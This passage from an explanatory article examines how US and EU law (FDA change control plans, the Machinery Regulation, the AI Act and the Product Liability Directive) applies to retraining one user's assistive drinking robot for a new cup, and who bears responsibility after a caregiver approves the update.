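| "The robot may still tip the cup about twice a week. I want to try it today: yes, no, or only if..." | User | Her choice and her conditions for that day | That the robot is safe |

The therapist and the caregiver complete the first two lines before they see any test results. The user answers last, after someone has gone through every other line with her, and the caregiver asks her again each day of the trial. If the answer on any line is "no", the robot keeps using the current version for the tall cup too, and nobody has to give a reason. The form covers ten drinks over at least three days and expires early if the cup, the straw or her headrest changes.

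## What does the law require of an update to one person's robot?

If the arm in the invented home counts as a medical device of the lowest risk class, as at least one commercial feeding robot does, probably no regulator or outside inspector in the United States or the European Union has to examine the cup update. The manufacturer must still keep the robot safe, and in the EU it can't transfer that duty to a caregiver who presses "approve". The US and the EU both have rules for changes that a manufacturer plans in advance, but these mainly cover riskier products, and as of December 2026 the main EU ones have not taken effect.

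### Medical device, machine or appliance?

A robot arm's legal category depends mostly on what the manufacturer sells it for. Under EU law, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to compensate for a disability. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also treats many aids to daily living as medical devices. If the manufacturer sells the same arm for household chores such as washing dishes, it is a machine or a household appliance, even if someone with a spinal cord injury buys it and uses it to get a drink.

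Obi is a tabletop robot that spoons food to a diner's mouth. Its product sheet describes it as an active Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, that compensates for an injury or disability and does not diagnose, treat or monitor any condition. School Health's *Obi Robotic Feeding Device* also lists it as Class I in the United States. To adapt Obi to one person, someone places the spoon in front of the diner's mouth, and Obi keeps that feeding position until someone teaches it another.

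Teaching Obi a position changes one stored setting, and the diner can see the effect at the next bite. The cup update could change billions of weights. A manufacturer could still argue that the two robots belong in the same class because they serve the same purpose.

US regulations classify a simple eating aid as a "daily activity assist device". The federal definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Daily activity assist device*, covers a modified adaptor or utensil that helps a patient perform a specific function. Manufacturers can sell such devices without first notifying the FDA. The FDA's *Product Classification* lists one of them, a grooming adaptor, as also exempt from most manufacturing-quality rules, but not from those on records and complaints.

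A device can lose the exemption if it relies on a fundamentally different technology from others of its type, and a robot arm with ten learned skills is very different from a modified spoon. The manufacturer of the invented arm might therefore need the FDA's permission. It would have to show either that the arm is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market (the 510(k) route) or that it is a new kind of device with manageable risks (the De Novo route).

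In the EU, the manufacturer of a Class I device like Obi itself declares that the device meets the rules. It must also keep technical documentation, manage risks throughout the product's life and report serious incidents. A notified body, an independent organization with government authority to check products, would have to assess a device in a higher class.

An arm for general household use might not fall under machinery law. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly an appliance, but an arm that holds a cup to someone's lips is harder to classify. If it is an appliance, general product-safety law applies, and the manufacturer again does not need approval before updating it.

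### The FDA's plan for changes decided in advance

If the arm does need the FDA's permission, a change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new application, so a manufacturer might have to apply again each time it updates the arm to handle a new cup. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative in which the manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

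Such a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install each one. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA's guidance creates no enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. But any change outside an authorized plan still needs the agency's review, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*.

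The FDA recommends that a plan include only a "limited number" of modifications, each specific enough to test, according to FDA Law Blog. The manufacturer also has to state how often updates will come, whether they will be the same on every device or vary by site, and whether they will install automatically, as The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown* explains. A plan can therefore cover devices that end up different from one another, and one woman's home would count as a site.

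An update is manual if a person has to do something before it takes effect, according to Mondaq's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The household's approval form would therefore make the cup update manual. The FDA wants especially clear limits on automatic updates, but a manufacturer shouldn't loosen its tests just because a caregiver has to approve the update.

The table sketches a plan for new cups. The numbers are invented.

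| Part of the plan | What it could contain | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The manufacturer may retrain the drinking skill for a cup up to 25 centimeters tall, using 20 to 100 corrections, at most once a month. The new weights control no other skill. | The family's next request may be for a new bowl, which the plan doesn't cover |
| Protocol: data and retraining | Software discards corrections that broke a force limit, mixes in old demonstrations and keeps test recordings out of training | All the new data come from one caregiver in one kitchen |
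| Protocol: testing | Each version makes 150 dry runs on a dummy. The new one must not tip the cup more often, and must stay below a third of the force limit. | The FDA reviewer knows nothing about the table, the lighting or the user's posture |
| Protocol: installation | The new version gains control in steps, and the old one stays ready | The manufacturer depends on a caregiver to run some of the steps |
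| Impact assessment | The benefit is fewer tipped cups. The risks include spills and pressure on the lips, each with a test or limit to control it. | The harm from a spill depends on whether this user can feel a burn |

The biggest difficulty is that the manufacturer has to write the tests, and the FDA has to accept them, before anyone knows what the user's home is like. The manufacturer could instead specify a procedure for generating the tests. For example, software could use a set rule to choose 30 cup positions from the past month's camera images, while the pass marks stay the same in every home. The FDA would then have to judge whether the procedure works in homes where nobody has tried it.

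The manufacturer could collect evidence for this before applying. Engineers would deliberately damage some policies, take them to a range of homes and ask ordinary caregivers to follow the recipe. If the recipe caught all of 29 damaged policies, each in a different home, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such damage in similar homes. That result would apply only to the kinds of damage the engineers had thought of.

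It is also unclear how the FDA would count cup updates in a thousand homes. It could treat them as one planned modification that the manufacturer repeats, or as a thousand different modifications, which would not be a limited number.

No authorized device seems to retrain a large network on one patient's recordings at home. The closest example may be the iLet insulin system, which the FDA cleared in 2023. It starts from the user's body weight and then adjusts doses to that person's glucose readings. But its dosing program stays the same and only the values it stores for each user change. Engineers can therefore study its behavior across the range of those values, which they can't do for a network with billions of weights.

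These plans also exist only for devices that need the FDA's permission. Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance* (2024) traces them to a December 2022 law on devices that require premarket approval or notification. If the arm keeps the exemption for daily activity aids, the manufacturer has no application to attach a plan to and can install the cup update without one. A careful manufacturer could still write a plan for its own use and give the household the information that The FDA Group lists for the labels of devices with a plan, such as what has changed and how users will hear about it.

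### Which European rules apply in December 2026?

Three recent EU laws deal with products that change after sale. One of them is the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the act's rules for high-risk AI in products by a year, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Law | Applies from | Main point for an update |
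|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer is liable for defects that its own updates introduce |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | A change that the manufacturer planned is not a "substantial modification" |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for AI in products | 2 August 2028 | A change that the provider set out in the first assessment needs no new one |

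A robot that reached the market in November 2026 predates all three.

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine normally takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also need either a new guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

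The cup update would almost never meet this definition, because a company that sells an arm intending to retrain it has planned the update. Even an unplanned update that pushed a spoon a centimeter too deep would increase a risk without necessarily requiring a new guard.

The manufacturer still has to consider such updates before it sells the robot, because its original risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the machine's "intended evolution". That includes hazards from objects the family hasn't bought yet, such as new cups. The manufacturer of a US medical device with a change control plan must also anticipate changes, but the FDA reviews that plan.

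The regulation has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that its list of definitions doesn't include. A robot that adjusts its own weights overnight would clearly qualify. The case is less clear for a robot that receives new weights from the manufacturer's server, because the manufacturer decides when the robot changes.

In either case, a notified body has to assess such a machine only if the self-evolving part performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm. In the invented home, a fixed safety layer stops the arm and the policy only moves it, so the manufacturer could do the whole assessment itself. If the manufacturer added a learned failure detector that could stop the arm, and retrained it with every update, a notified body would probably have to assess the detector. Outside experts would check the part that limits force and speed only if that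 part learns. They would never check the policy, which can spill hot tea on the user while staying within those limits.

The regulation also requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any change to that software. A log of safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload, in case an authority asks for it. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and someone must be able to correct it at any time.

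Some of the requirements are written for people who can move away. If neither the operator nor the machine can check that the danger zone is empty, the machine must give a warning before it starts. People nearby must then have time to leave or prevent the start. The hypothetical user can't leave, so she needs a switch that prevents the arm from starting.

If the arm is a medical device, medical-device law takes precedence for any risk it addresses more specifically than machinery law does, and the machinery requirements can cover the remaining risks.

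The AI Act has a rule for planned changes that resembles the FDA's. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. But AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. A Class I device like Obi doesn't need one, and neither does a machine like the invented arm, whose safety functions are fixed. The high-risk rules might therefore not apply to the robot, even though a mistake by its policy could injure someone.

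For machines, the Digital Omnibus replaces most of the AI Act's high-risk rules with requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it. Medical devices stay under the AI Act. If the arm belonged to a higher medical device class, the manufacturer couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by calling the policy "user assistance", because AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health.

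A high-risk robot model that reaches the market before August 2028 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The Digital Omnibus does not settle whether retraining a policy for one home is a significant change. If it is, retraining an older robot to handle a new cup after that date could bring it under the high-risk rules, and the manufacturer might prefer to stop offering personal updates for it.

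Manufacturers can also follow voluntary technical standards. In the EU, a product that meets an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard but has no test for a policy retrained for one home. It also excludes medical devices, so it might not apply to the invented arm. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots more broadly.

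### Who is responsible after a caregiver presses "approve"?

In the EU, responsibility stays mainly with the manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer takes responsibility for a machine's compliance when it draws up the declaration of conformity. If it later has reason to believe the machine doesn't comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall it. The caregiver's stop button doesn't change this, because an emergency stop may back up other safeguards but not replace them. A manufacturer that tested a policy badly would have a weak defense if it argued that the caregiver should have stopped the arm.

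Compensation for injuries falls under a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, and a court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market, but not if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control. If the cup update injures the user, the company can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

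The user would struggle to prove a defect in billions of weights. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that a defect is likely. The case could therefore depend on the company's test results and force logs.

The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so the user could still claim compensation even if the approval form made the caregiver responsible for the policy. The user's compensation also stays the same if a third party's mistake contributed to the injury, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the cost from the third party under national law.

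The court may reduce an injured user's compensation if she, or someone for whom she is responsible, was at fault. Some disabled people employ their own caregivers, and national courts would have to decide whether a user is responsible for such a caregiver in this sense. They would also have to decide whether approving an update is a fault if nobody in the home could have detected its dangers.

The legal requirements may change if someone other than the manufacturer retrains the robot. Suppose the user's son fine-tunes the policy himself, and the result is different enough to count as a substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation exempts non-professional users from a manufacturer's duties if they modify their own machine for their own use. But the robot belongs to his mother and he modified it for her, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover him. A care agency that did the same for a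 client would have an even weaker claim to the exemption.

In the United States, compensation for an injury depends mostly on state law. A court may divide the blame among everyone who contributed to the injury, or ask whether the user knowingly accepted the risk. Warning a user on the approval form that the robot may tip her cup twice a week helps her make a better decision, but the manufacturer can later argue that she accepted the risk of spills.
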